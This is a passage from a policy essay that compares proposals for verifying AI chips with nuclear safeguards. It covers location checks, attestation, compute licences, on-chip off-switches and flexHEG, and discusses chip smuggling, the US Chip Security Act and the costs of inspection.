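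BIS would do better to look for chips that keep failing, and the unsigned outline recommends comparing results over hours or days before flagging any chip. If errors were unrelated, an honest chip would have a one-in-a-billion chance of failing three days in a row, and a fleet of a million would produce such an alarm about once in three years. But network errors can be related. An internet provider may route a data centre's traffic through another country for weeks, and every chip there could fail until someone finds out why. If a tenth of the 1,000 false alarms had a lasting cause like this, 100 chips would still be failing on the third day.

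Faults that affect a whole site at least reduce the number of places to visit. If the million chips were split equally among 1,000 data centres and each fault affected one entire site, BIS would have to deal with one wrongly flagged site a day. It could resolve many cases remotely by tracing the network route or asking the internet provider. If that worked nine times out of ten, inspectors would still make about 36 unnecessary visits a year, on top of those to sites where chips really had disappeared. Avellar and Grunewald favour using ping first, then video and finally a visit. They report that BIS already struggles to carry out its checks with a small budget and outdated technology, and suggest that accredited private auditors do some of the work.

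An in-person inspection may also fail to show where chips are. According to a 2026 indictment that Avellar and Grunewald describe, three men connected with the server maker Super Micro conspired to smuggle chips to China. The scheme allegedly replaced servers that had already left for China with non-working copies bearing the manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection. Nuclear inspectors guard against dummy fuel assemblies by measuring some of the fuel, and chip inspectors would need to test some of the servers. They could have a server sign a new number while they watched, which a non-working copy could not do.

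### What Nvidia has put into use

Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software, announced in December 2025 and already in data centres, does part of this job. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) describes it as a free service, also available as open source, that lets customers see where their chips are, monitor their condition and check their integrity cryptographically. According to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026), the tool uses server data and communication delays to assess whether chips are at authorised locations.

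On 30 November 2026 Nvidia said it would require the tool outside the United States at "neoclouds", newer cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips. By then Fleet Intelligence covered more than 100,000 data-centre chips, less than a quarter of the number that Epoch AI thinks smugglers took to China in two years. Nvidia will also keep visiting customers to check that its products are where they should be. In South-East Asia, cloud companies reportedly have to join a monitoring programme to be official partners, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*.

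Some companies may readily accept this. An executive at International Computer Concepts, an American Nvidia partner with a base in Malaysia, told Martin that the firm would adopt the tool if it helped customers get approval to buy chips. But he worried that new rules would slow business with honest buyers.

Fleet Intelligence still falls short of the system that CSET recommends. Nvidia presents it as a way for customers to verify their own products for BIS audits, so much of the evidence would come from the buyer, using the seller's software, and both have an interest in the sale going ahead. Nvidia has confirmed that the tool could indicate which country a chip is in, but Newsroom America reports that the company would not say whether the technology could prevent smuggling.

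Even so, a count of the chips that answer could be useful if someone compared it with the number sold. Press reports cited by Epoch AI say that Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, while Nvidia found equipment equivalent to only about 86,000 at its sites. The calculation is the same one that nuclear inspectors use for material unaccounted for:

136,000 − 86,000 = 50,000 chips

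Chips are separate items, like fuel assemblies, so the difference should be zero once the company has accounted for chips in storage, in transit or resold. The figures do not prove that the missing chips went to China. But regular reports from every chip Megaspeed had installed, checked against Nvidia's sales records, might have revealed the gap much sooner.

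## Could an AI chip report or limit its own use?

A location check can show that a chip is in a Malaysian data centre, but not whether it is training a prohibited model there. Researchers have therefore proposed chips that would record their own work, or that would stop unless someone authorised them to continue. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) points out that some of these features might need only new firmware or drivers, because recent chips already contain suitable security hardware. Others would need a new chip.

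### Proving what software is running

In attestation, a chip uses its built-in secret key to sign a statement about its identity or the software it is running. The chip starts only with firmware that the manufacturer has signed. According to *ai attestation*, a page from the security software vendor Fortanix, an Nvidia chip's signed report covers its identity, firmware version, driver and memory protection. Nvidia's online service, or a local one at sites without internet access, compares the report with the expected values. Nvidia offers attestation on its Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips.

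Attestation was meant for cloud customers, who want evidence about a rented machine that does not come from the company renting it out. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American AI risk group, explains that the customer gets this evidence from the chip itself. A regulator could use attestation in the same way.

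A developer needs a longer record to show how it trained a model. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, describe work on this by EQTY Lab and Mithril Security. In EQTY Lab's approach, keys in the server's processor and the AI chip sign a record of the software the machine loads first, and a temporary key signs any code or data that follows. An auditor can then check the developer's logs against the signatures. Because the logs reveal much about the developer's methods, Petrie and Aarne suggest either keeping them on site, like an aircraft's flight recorder, unless there is an incident, or releasing them only after a delay.

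The nearest nuclear counterpart to a chip's attestation of its software is the check of design information, in which inspectors compare a finished building with its plans. But a developer can run approved software in the morning, collect the attestation and run something else in the afternoon. A regulator would therefore also need to know what the chip ran during the rest of the day.

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, propose that data centres keep a register of what their chips do. A verifier would rerun part of the declared work on computers that both sides trust, and the data centre would then have to show that too little time remained for a violation:

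unverified chip-hours = (chips × hours) − verified chip-hours

Verifying the work done by a data centre's chips is the closest that AI comes to the nuclear material balance, but a small unverified share can still matter. Suppose a data centre has 10,000 chips, each performing 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a verifier confirms 95 per cent of a month's work. The other 5 per cent is 360,000 chip-hours, or about 1.3 × 10²⁴ operations. Eight such months would exceed 10²⁵ operations, the level above which the European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk.

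Nvidia's attestation was also limited to a single server in April 2025, according to Petrie and Aarne, whereas the largest training runs use many thousands of chips. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, still considered this limit the main obstacle to using attestation for whole training runs, but relied on a 2025 source.

### Licences that run out

An operating licence would go further, because the chip would not work properly without one. CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) proposes a security module on every high-performance data-centre chip. The module would block the chip if it lacked up-to-date firmware or, where the rules required one, a current licence from the manufacturer or a regulator. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes licences for a fixed amount of computation. When that amount ran low, the chip would request more, either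 over a network or through a person.

Ansari describes a scheme from RAND, an American research organisation, in which an unlicensed chip would run at 1 per cent of its normal performance. RAND compared it to Intel On Demand, which already unlocks extra processor features for customers who pay.

The licence is a small signed file, and the chip can check the signature without an internet connection. Deciding how long a licence should last is harder. Petrie and Aarne note that if chips need a new licence every three months, an owner can ignore a new rule for up to three months, but frequent renewals burden the operator. The chip also needs a reliable clock. If it measured time by counting its own processing cycles, an owner could leave chips idle and save the permission for later.

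The licensing authority could also require evidence of how the owner had used the chip since the last renewal. An owner who refused to provide it would lose the use of the chip, which would address short periods of unreported use. Petrie and Aarne think that modified firmware on existing chips might be enough for this, though it would be easier to defeat than purpose-built hardware.

*Resourced Authority* (2026), which models how people might jointly govern AI agents, points out that whoever holds the signing key is the governing authority. That could be a regulator, an escrow agent or a group in which some minimum number must sign. Petrie and Aarne propose such a group for approving firmware updates. Suppose that seven governments hold keys and five must sign. The number that can block a decision is

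7 − 5 + 1 = 3

If three governments refuse to sign an update, the old rules remain in force, which protects owners from new restrictions. But under the same voting rule, those governments could shut the chips down by refusing to sign a licence renewal. Designers could include a basic level of performance that can't be revoked, but Petrie and Aarne warn that nobody could then fix a security flaw in this fallback without the users' cooperation.

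### Counting the computation

A licence for a fixed amount of computation can be enforced only if the operations are counted. Rules like the EU's also depend on a count, because they use the number of operations in training as a rough guide to what a model can do. Regulators currently rely on developers for these figures. Nvidia's H100 already counts its operations, but its designers intended the counters for debugging, and Ansari considers them the weakest option against someone who wants to cheat.

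Counting operations becomes harder when many chips work together. In an example from Petrie and Aarne, one chip performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to a second, which performs 1,000 more and sends it back. If each chip kept a single running total, the second would report 3,000, and the first would add this to its own 2,000 and get 5,000 instead of the correct total of 3,000.

The proposed solution is for each chip to keep a log with a separate entry for every chip whose work it has used, and to send this log with its data. The receiving chip compares the log with its own and keeps the higher figure for each entry, so no work is counted twice. Each entry takes about 28 bytes, so a log for a million chips would take about 28 megabytes, which is small compared with the gigabytes that chips normally exchange.

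A developer could still stop training just below the limit, save the partly trained model and later load it as if it were ordinary data. Petrie and Aarne would therefore require an auditor to vouch for large amounts of outside data, or make the developer wait before using it. They estimate that with a limit of 10²⁶ operations and a three-month wait, a run of 10²⁷ operations would take at least 30 months.

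The counter most closely resembles the online enrichment monitor used in nuclear facilities. Both take readings while the equipment runs and produce a figure to compare with an agreed limit. But an enrichment limit stays meaningful for decades, whereas a computation limit becomes outdated as developers find ways to get more from the same amount of computation. They can train a small model on the output of a large one, or let a model compute for longer before it answers. Fine-tuning an existing model typically takes less than 1 per cent of the original training computation. Ansari concludes that any limit would need continual adjustment, and eventually tests of the models themselves.

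### Ten thousand small locks

If a chip has only one security module, an attacker can focus on that module. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, spread across the chip. Each would control something the chip cannot work without, such as a switch that sends data left or right.

When the chip starts, each block has an allowance of zero. It generates a random number, which the chip's owner passes to the licensing authority. The authority signs the number and returns it as a licence. The block checks the signature, adds to its allowance and deducts one for each operation. When the allowance reaches zero, the block stops and the calculations go wrong. Nobody has to send an "off" signal, which might never reach a smuggled chip in a shielded room.

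Petrie estimates that the blocks would take up very little of the chip. The circuit that checks signatures needs about 9,000 logic gates of four transistors each, which he rounds up to 40,000 transistors for a block. For 10,000 blocks on an H100, which has 80 billion transistors, that gives

40,000 × 10,000 = 400 million transistors

400 million ÷ 80 billion = 0.5 per cent

This count of transistors leaves out most of the difficulty. Designers would have to fit 10,000 blocks among circuits arranged for speed, and Petrie acknowledges that this could complicate the layout. A faulty block could also stop a chip that its owner was using legally. Ansari doubts that 40,000 transistors per block would be enough to include protection against attackers who measure a block's power use or deliberately make it malfunction. If each block needed five times as many, the blocks' share of the chip's transistors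 would rise to 2.5 per cent.

The estimate also leaves out the running of the system. Petrie says the chip would have to send out about 10 kilobytes of random numbers at each renewal, which may worry data centres that deliberately have no outside connection. But his main design uses 16-byte numbers, so if all 10,000 blocks sent their own, the total would be 160 kilobytes. Elsewhere he assumes two renewals a day. For a million chips, the authority would then have to sign

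10,000 × 1,000,000 × 2 = 20 billion licences a day

or about 230,000 a second. Longer licences would reduce the load, and would also give the authority time to recover from a fault. If someone destroyed every copy of its keys, the chips would never work again, so Petrie recommends encrypted backups in several places.

### A second processor in the same box

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEG, would put the checking in a separate processor. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes a "guarantee processor" that sits between the AI chip and the outside world and can read the instructions and data passing in either direction. A tamper-proof enclosure surrounds the chip and the processor. The processor could sign a claim that a developer had trained a model with less than a certain amount of computation, without revealing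 the exact figure or the code. The design is meant to avoid exposing the owner's secrets, as a monitor on a data centre's cables would.

Petrie and Aarne explain how the checking might work. The developer's software declares each calculation, and the guarantee processor repeats a random sample to see whether the results match. They suggest giving it about 1/192 of the power of an Nvidia Blackwell chip, enough to repeat the work of one of the chip's 192 main computing units. If it rechecked one calculation in 192 and the developer lied about 1,000 of them, the chance of catching at least one lie would be

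1 − (191/192)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 99.5 per cent

For ten lies, the chance of detection would be only about 5 per cent. Sampling therefore defends well against a large secret training run but poorly against a small deception, and it works only if the processor sees the real data.

The records would also be very large. Petrie and Aarne estimate that describing the calculations would take about 10 kilobytes a second for each chip, so 100,000 chips would produce a gigabyte every second. The processors would have to summarise this data as it was produced, and researchers don't yet know how to do that for most kinds of rule. Some rules would be impossible to check this way. Petrie and colleagues give the example of a model searching for security flaws, which does the same computation whether the user wants to repair the flaws or exploit them.

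The states involved would also have to choose who sets the rules and whether the processor enforces them. Petrie and colleagues would allow anyone from the chip's owner to a large group of states to control the rules. If the processor only verifies claims, its enclosure has to show that someone has opened it. If it enforces rules, the enclosure has to disable the chip before an intruder can bypass them, perhaps by blowing thousands of tiny fuses. (Whether any enclosure could withstand a determined state is a separate problem.)

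An AI chip that only reports its use for verification is much like a sealed instrument cabinet in a nuclear plant, which inspectors trust even though it stands in the operator's building. A chip that also enforces limits on its use is like a cabinet that can also close the plant's valves.

FlexHEG's supporters at first hoped to avoid much of the nuclear model. An early outline, *flex HEGs memo* (2024), suggested that on-chip checks would remove the need for central chip registers, location checks and even human inspections. A year later, Petrie and colleagues expected an international system to need a register of all powerful chips, monitoring of the factories that make them and physical inspections of the most important data centres.

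MIRI's *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes a verification method that doesn't require a chip both sides trust. Verifiers would copy data from the network cables and repeat some of the computation in a separate, physically monitored facility. This is closer to how inspectors check an enrichment plant, using instruments on the pipes without opening the centrifuges.

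### How much of this exists?

Ansari sorted 20 proposed mechanisms into seven for monitoring, six for verification and seven for enforcement, and rated each for readiness. Different versions of some mechanisms received different ratings.

| Rating | What it means | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Currently deployable | Working prototypes or products exist | Physical inspection, cloud billing records, export controls |
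| Near-term | Needs engineering but no basic research | Location checks by software, chip registers, commercial attestation |
| Requires R&D | Plausible but has no working prototype | Secure counters, licences enforced by hardware, distributed off-switches, flexHEG |
| Speculative | Only a concept | Training runs that need several parties' cryptographic approval |

Ansari then considered which mechanisms would suit domestic regulation, a deal between two states, a multilateral treaty and voluntary action by companies. Domestic regulators can do a lot with records cloud companies already keep. A treaty needs evidence that rivals will believe, and he found that the mechanisms it needs most, including secure counters and off-switches, are the least mature.

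Physical inspection is an exception. Ansari rates it as ready now and includes it in the core of a treaty system. Scher and Thiergart argue that countries can often make up for missing technology by giving inspectors more access. The gap in readiness is therefore mainly a problem for governments that want verification without letting foreign inspectors into their data centres.

Ansari based the ratings on his own reading of published work and took the more cautious view where sources disagreed. Chip companies or intelligence agencies may have got further in private, but the public evidence is limited. Petrie and Aarne mention a flexHEG prototype that measures a chip's power use in detail, which is much less than checking its calculations. Ansari reported that, as of April 2026, nobody had manufactured the off-switch or the flexHEG design, or tested either against physical attack. Of the five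 proposals, only attestation was a commercial product for AI chips.

### How long would it take?

CNAS estimated in 2024 that leading companies could develop adequately secure mechanisms in 18 months to four years. According to Ansari, CNAS allowed another four years in the same study for enough of the new chips to come into use, which makes five and a half to eight years in total.

Petrie and Aarne reach a similar range by another route. They allow one to four years to add the hardware to all the leading chip designs, and then use research by Epoch AI to estimate that older chips would remain useful for the most advanced work for another 2.7 to 3.9 years:

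1 + 2.7 = 3.7 years at best

4 + 3.9 = 7.9 years at worst

Retrofitting could be faster. Petrie and Aarne think deployment might take two to four years if new firmware or add-on parts worked with existing chips. One candidate is the network card, which carries data between servers and can be supplied by a company other than the chip designer. In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart estimated that engineers making a serious effort could design and test one form of flexHEG in less than two years, before retrofitting it. Ansari found no such device 17 months later.

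These estimates are less independent than they look. Onni Aarne worked on both the CNAS report and the flexHEG studies, and James Petrie wrote or co-wrote all the main designs for off-switches and flexHEG. Both know the subject well but also want governments and companies to fund the work. Petrie and colleagues say they are "confident that some variant of this proposal is technically feasible", but concede that early versions may be less secure and support only simpler rules.

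A few companies now make nearly all advanced chips, so a small number of governments could require new features in them. Ansari expects this leverage to weaken by about 2032 on a pessimistic view or 2036 on an optimistic one, as other countries build chip factories and developers learn to train models across scattered sites. If chip designers started in January 2027 and took five and a half to eight years, they would finish between mid-2032 and the start of 2035. The dates are rough, but on the pessimistic view even the fastest schedule would finish slightly too late.

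### Stopping the machine

The IAEA can detect and report a violation, but it cannot remotely shut down a reactor or an enrichment plant. A plant whose owner has broken the rules keeps running until someone persuades or forces the owner to stop. By contrast, a chip with an expiring licence stops unless someone decides to renew the licence.

A chip that needs a regularly renewed licence to keep running could remove a serious weakness of safeguards, the uncertain delay between detecting a violation and stopping it. The licence's expiry date limits that delay. If the authority discovered a violation the day after renewing a 90-day licence, the chip would run for another 89 days. With a weekly licence, it would run for another six. The authority could stop the chip by refusing to renew the licence, without knowing where the chip was.

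But mistakes would matter more than they do in nuclear safeguards. When an IAEA camera loses its connection, the reactor keeps running and an inspector comes to look. If a data centre lost contact with the licensing authority for long enough, its chips would stop, even if the owner had done nothing wrong. A false alarm at an enrichment plant leads to a visit that wastes both sides' time. The same error in a licensing system could shut down a hospital's computers along with a secret training run, unless the authority investigated before refusing to renew a licence. Investigating would take time, so licences would lose some of the speed that makes them attractive.

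The closest nuclear parallel to refusing to renew a chip's licence is a supplier withholding fuel or spare parts. But a reactor's owner can look for another supplier and may have months of fuel left, whereas only the holder of the right key can renew a chip's licence.

The US Chip Security Act has so far focused on detection. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman 2026) quotes the version that a House committee passed in March 2026. The bill's central requirement is that exported chips have a mechanism that allows "reliable verification" of whether someone has illegally diverted them. A physical inspection could satisfy this requirement, which does not call for chips to stop working.

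A programmable chip, though, can be changed from detecting to disabling after it is sold. CNAS presents it as an advantage that governments could have the features built in now and decide later whether to use them. A flexHEG processor that began by verifying claims could start enforcing rules after a firmware update, if the parties with the keys approved it. Designers could prevent this by making part of the system impossible to change, but flexHEG would then lose some of the flexibility it is named for. A state that accepts an IAEA camera does not have to consider this possibility, because no software update could let the camera shut down the plant.

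## Who makes designers build verification in, and when?

Chip designers would have to start work on many of these features years before any government used them, and they have little reason to do so unless a law or a large customer requires it. Reactor designers are in much the same position. Since 1992 the IAEA has been entitled to see plans for new nuclear facilities much earlier than before, but it still cannot make a designer act on what inspectors need.

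### The 1992 rule

Every comprehensive safeguards agreement comes with detailed subsidiary arrangements. One clause in them, Code 3.1, sets the date by which a state must give the IAEA design information about a new facility. Until 1992, as Mayhew explains, the deadline was 180 days before nuclear material arrived. If a plant took six years to build, the IAEA might first hear of it when this much of the construction time had passed:

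(2,190 days − 180 days) ÷ 2,190 days ≈ 92 per cent

A state could therefore build for years without telling the IAEA anything, and break no rule. In 1992, the year after Iraq's secret programme came to light, the IAEA's Board of Governors approved a change. Under modified Code 3.1, the information is due as soon as the state decides to build a facility or authorises its construction, whichever comes first. (Iran accepted the new rule and later suspended it.)

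The change gave inspectors time, which they had lacked at Tokai, to observe construction and prepare their equipment. It also made an undeclared construction site a breach in itself. But by the time a government decides to build a plant, it has often chosen a supplier, and with it most of the design. At Rokkasho, the IAEA had the plans very early but could do little with them, partly because its own requirements were not ready. The duty still falls only on the state, not on the company that draws the plans.

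In a joint white paper written after a workshop in 2021, the Finnish and Belgian nuclear regulators said that deadlines alone don't make operators think about safeguards early. At the time, European Union rules required operators of major facilities to send preliminary design information at least 200 days before construction began. Unless a regulator or a national law pushed them to do more, most operators sent everything in one batch close to the deadline, because that looked cheaper in the short term. By then engineers had settled most of the design. At Olkiluoto 3, a Finnish power reactor, late planning left some seals hard to reach, and strict computer-security rules made it difficult to send data off the site.

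Finland changed its nuclear law in 2008 because of this experience. Rules that its regulator adopted in 2011 require preliminary design information within 60 days after parliament ratifies the decision in principle to allow a new facility. This is meant to lead the operator to include safeguards in its invitation to bid, so that vendors learn of the requirements before they offer a design.

Belgium has only non-binding recommendations, but its regulator has used them actively. Before preliminary design began on new spent-fuel stores at the Doel and Tihange power stations, the regulator sent the operator a note setting out its expectations for safety, security and safeguards. The operator replied with a file of design options, which helped the operator pass the constraints on to designers and vendors. The two regulators consider this a success, though they give no figures for the time or money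 it saved.

Finland requires the operator to provide information early but does not require a vendor to change anything, so its rule is not quite a licensing condition for safeguards by design. In 2024, Mayhew found no state on record as requiring designers to practise safeguards by design as part of licensing, and no government required it before licensing a reactor for export. Britain's design review, which GE Hitachi's small reactor is going through, includes questions about safeguards, but it comes before anyone applies to build at a particular site.

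### Everyone waits for someone else

Mayhew describes a "Catch-22" in which the IAEA expects governments and industry to put safeguards by design into practice, governments expect industry to do it, and industry, if it looks to anyone, looks back to the IAEA.

The IAEA has too little money and too few staff to approach all the developers of more than 80 small reactor designs about safeguards, and if it approached only some, it might seem to favour their products. Governments that run support programmes for the IAEA have similar worries. Some designers do contact the agency, but they often hope for an endorsement that would help them sell reactors, which the IAEA cannot give. Mayhew believes that most developers of advanced reactors either do not know about safeguards requirements or are not considering them.

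The IAEA has tried to address ignorance with guides and training days, but incentives are harder to change. In *Implementing Safeguards-by-Design* (2010), Bjornard, Bean and colleagues at American national laboratories pointed out that an owner comparing the lifetime costs of designs has no motive to include the IAEA's costs. A layout that saves inspectors weeks of work every year can therefore look no better to the owner than one that doesn't.

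Mayhew suggests that buyers could demand safeguards features, which would give vendors a commercial reason to provide them. This suits a large plant designed for one customer, such as those the Finnish rules are written for, but it works less well for a factory-built reactor because the first foreign buyer may not appear until the design is finished.

Governments could also require safeguards by design as a condition of a licence, as Mayhew proposes. This would have the most effect in the countries where the designers work. But many designers work in nuclear-weapon states, which are not obliged to let the IAEA inspect reactors of the same design at home, so their regulators would be imposing the requirement mainly for the benefit of other countries.

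### Why safety by design did better

American officials had already persuaded designers to take safety seriously from the start. Between 2005 and 2008, the US Department of Energy reviewed how its nuclear projects dealt with safety during design and adopted new standards as a result. Bjornard and colleagues modelled their version of safeguards by design on this process. They proposed that designers keep a "safeguards effectiveness report", which would record what inspectors need and how the design provides it, becoming more detailed as the design matured. By the end of the preliminary design stage, the report would specify the minimum space, power, data links and wall openings for safeguards equipment.

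The paperwork of safety by design was easier to copy than the motive behind it. A 2010 PNNL report, which Mayhew quotes, concluded that the pressures behind safety by design had been much stronger than those behind safeguards by design. The department's senior managers were so committed to safety by design that the work "could not be permitted to fail".

The department also had an advantage over the IAEA because it owned and paid for the facilities, so designers who wanted the work had to follow its rules. The IAEA does not buy reactors, and no one else with comparable power over designers has made safeguards a priority. It probably also matters that an accident directly harms the plant's owner, while an undetected diversion mostly harms other countries. Mayhew reports that designers of advanced reactors often put safety first, security second and safeguards last.

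Both Mayhew and Bjornard et al. give evidence that a determined customer can change how designers work, which is what matters for chips. Neither measures how much safer or cheaper the department's facilities became.

### A condition on exports

The US government does not buy most AI chips, but it can stop designers from exporting them. The Chip Security Act would use that power to make verification a condition of export. In 2024, no government was doing anything comparable for reactors.

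Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who once designed chips, told Reuters in May 2025 that he wanted rules to track exported chips and stop unlicensed ones from starting up. Later that month, Foster and others introduced a narrower bill. Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025) describes the House version, which had eight sponsors from both parties and would have required chip makers to add location-verification technology to chips before export. Senator Tom Cotton, a Republican, introduced the Senate version. According to *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from CSIS, a Washington think tank, the draft avoided any suggestion of a compulsory off-switch and left a later study to examine features such as slowing a chip down.

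An amendment filed with the House Rules Committee (2025) in August gave industry more time, extending the main deadline from 180 days to one year. It also called for technology that was "feasible and appropriate" when the law took effect. The House Foreign Affairs Committee kept the longer deadline in the text it passed in March 2026, which Rehman compares with the original.

| Requirement | May 2025 bill | March 2026 committee text |
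|---|---|---|
| Exported chips must have a security mechanism | 180 days after enactment | One year after enactment |
| Companies must report suspected diversion or tampering | Rule due in 180 days | Rule due in one year |
| The government assesses stronger mechanisms | One year after enactment | Two years after enactment |
| The Commerce Department requires any stronger mechanisms it considers appropriate | Compulsory | Optional, within two years of the assessment |

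The committee also defined a "chip security mechanism" broadly, as software, firmware, hardware or physical security. Its examples include periodic audits at the customer's site and location signals from the chip. One mechanism is enough, and the Commerce Department decides which. An exporter might therefore comply by sending auditors, without the chip's designer changing anything. Only the stronger mechanisms are likely to need new hardware, and Commerce could decide not to require them.

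Rehman, who has no legal background, also seems right to object that a company could satisfy a requirement for "periodic" audits with visits the customer knows about well in advance, which would give a smuggler time to prepare. At enrichment plants, inspectors expect to be in the centrifuge hall within two hours.

In July 2026 lawmakers moved to add the Act to the annual defence bill, along with two other measures to restrict China's access to chips and chipmaking equipment. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) described this as an escalation of the technology rivalry between the US and China. The defence bill is an attractive place for such measures because Congress has passed one every year for more than half a century.

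The three measures gained support in November after reports that Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, had had a relationship with a suspected Chinese intelligence agent. Lawmakers and campaigners said this made Congress more likely to act, according to Reuters' *Nvidia Spy Allegations Likely To Spur Laws To Tighten China's Access* (2026). Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reported that Scott, the chair of the Senate Banking Committee, first signalled his support on 3 December. His approval was the last the measures needed to go into the bill, according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026). As of 4 December, congressional leaders had not released the final text, so the Act was not yet law and its deadlines could still change.

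### What the industry said and did

Chip companies mostly left public opposition to their trade associations. In July 2025, the Semiconductor Industry Association, TechNet and others wrote to the House Foreign Affairs Committee about the bill's "burdensome" tracking requirements. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports that the groups wanted a full review of technical feasibility and standards before Congress legislated. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association still doubted that the tracking was feasible.

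The objection is reasonable for new hardware. CSIS, which also wanted an independent feasibility review first, notes that major chip changes typically take two to three years, so no designer could have made them in 180 days. But the objection is much weaker for location checks that need only new firmware and servers. Transformer cites an IAPS estimate that Nvidia could introduce these in as little as six months. There is also a risk of another stalemate, because nobody can show that a system works across a million chips until many chips have it.

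Foster's November 2026 account of his talks with Nvidia suggests that the industry's engineers were less cautious than its public position. He recalled their reaction as "yeah, of course we can do this". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) adds that he did not ask why Nvidia was not adopting such tools voluntarily. Nvidia has not confirmed his account, and Foster, as a sponsor of the bill, has an interest in showing that it is practicable.

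But Nvidia's actions support him. On 30 November, the day before Huang was due to appear before Congress, the company said it would require neoclouds abroad to use Fleet Intelligence. Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*, reports that it also created the post of chief compliance officer, who answers to both Huang and the board. Huang had said in 2025 that there was no evidence of AI chip diversion, but on 3 December 2026 he acknowledged to senators that people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China.

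The threat of a law seems to have achieved in months what decades of encouragement have not achieved with most reactor vendors. Nvidia's dominance of the market helped, because the company could impose the tool on its customers. But Nvidia chose a tool it already had and has not promised to design new verification hardware. It can also relax its own rule more easily than a legal requirement.

### Should the hardware or the rules come first?

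Designers who want to build in stronger verification today don't know what future rules will require. Foster plans to introduce a stricter bill in 2027 under which advanced chips would need a licence to operate, and a chip could not connect until someone had verified its licence. The bill would revive the part of his 2025 plan that the Chip Security Act left out. A chip designed only to report its location might be useless for enforcing such a law.

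Waiting for the rules has an obvious cost, which the Act's own deadlines illustrate. Suppose that it becomes law at the end of 2026 with the committee's text unchanged, and that the government takes all the time it is allowed:

- By the end of 2028, it would finish its assessment of stronger mechanisms.
- If designers started then and needed two to three years, the new chips would be ready between the end of 2030 and the end of 2031.
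- If older chips stayed useful for another 2.7 to 3.9 years, as Petrie and Aarne assume, the new ones would not take over the most advanced work until some time between late 2033 and late 2035.

If designers waited until Commerce imposed a requirement at the end of 2030, everything would happen two years later. Even the fastest of these schedules finishes after 2032, Ansari's pessimistic estimate of when the chipmaking countries' leverage will weaken. Commerce could move much faster than the deadlines require, but a government that waited for every rule to be settled might by then have lost the power to impose them.

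The nuclear record also suggests that the rules may never be completely settled in time for designers. Companies told Bjornard and colleagues that designers need to know the safeguards requirements early, perhaps by the preliminary design stage. Yet at large and complex plants, the IAEA and the state often keep revising the safeguards approach until shortly before start-up, even though the purpose of nuclear safeguards has hardly changed since the 1970s. Governments have not yet agreed what they would want to verify about AI.

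The alternative is to build programmable hardware first and choose the rules later, as the flexHEG designers and CNAS researchers propose. This looks similar to the IAEA's advice that reactor designers leave cable ducts and brackets for instruments that nobody has chosen yet. A few inexpensive provisions made early can keep many options open. Nvidia, for example, built a signing key into its chips before there was any location rule, and that key can now sign replies to a landmark server.

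A cable duct does nothing until someone installs an instrument, and the IAEA and the host can discuss that instrument first, as they do in the joint committee at J-MOX. With a programmable security processor, most of the capability is in place before anyone has agreed on its purpose. The buyer has to accept both the current rule and the procedure for making new ones. The nuclear practice of leaving room for equipment is therefore only weak support for installing powerful equipment in advance.

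Programmable hardware can also turn out to measure the wrong thing. Inspectors at Rokkasho can improve the software that analyses the tank readings, but the gauges will still not measure plutonium concentration. Similarly, new firmware could change a limit on computation, but a counter of operations would be little help if governments decided to regulate what a model can do instead of how much computation went into it.

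Governments should probably treat the features that any verification scheme would need separately from those that depend on the scheme's rules. For almost any kind of verification, a chip must be able to prove its identity and what firmware it is running, and its casing must show whether someone has opened it. Governments could ask for these features now and use inspections and location checks in the meantime. The case for requiring circuits that can shut a chip down is much weaker until governments have agreed who could use them and when.

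Mistakes in this early hardware would at least be shorter-lived than mistakes in a nuclear plant. A reactor may run for 60 years with whatever openings its designer left in the walls. A chip designer can correct a bad choice in a later generation, although chips already sold will keep their faults until their owners replace them.

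## What do built-in safeguards cost, and who pays?

Designers are reluctant to build in verification partly because of the cost. Someone has to buy and install the equipment, then maintain it and pay inspectors once the plant or chip is in use. Designing for verification also takes engineers' time and may delay the project. The owner may lose output during an inspection, and the designer may lose customers who would rather buy something else. Published figures are reasonably good for the inspectors' budgets but poor for almost all the other costs.

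### What governments spend on inspectors

In 2018 the government had to estimate the cost of a national safeguards system because Britain was leaving Euratom. *Nuclear Safeguards Regulations* (2018), an assessment by the business ministry (BEIS), compared the new system with staying in Euratom.

| Item | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Regulator's cost of setting up the system, to December 2020 | About £28 million |
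| Regulator's running costs | £8.6–10.5 million a year |
| Nuclear operators' extra cost of adapting | £0.5–0.8 million in total |
| Nuclear operators' extra running costs | £60,000–100,000 a year |
| Saving on contributions to Euratom | £3.3–4.9 million a year |

The regulator needed a new computer system and a team of 30 to 35 people. The ministry expected the change to cost about £63 million more over ten years than it saved. This estimate covers only the costs that would change. British plants already kept the records and admitted the inspectors that Euratom required, so the operators' share looks tiny.

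The ministry left open who would pay in the long run. Nuclear companies already pay for nearly all of the regulator's work on safety and security, and in 2017 the regulator recovered 97 per cent of its operating costs from them. The government could charge them for safeguards in the same way or let taxpayers pay.
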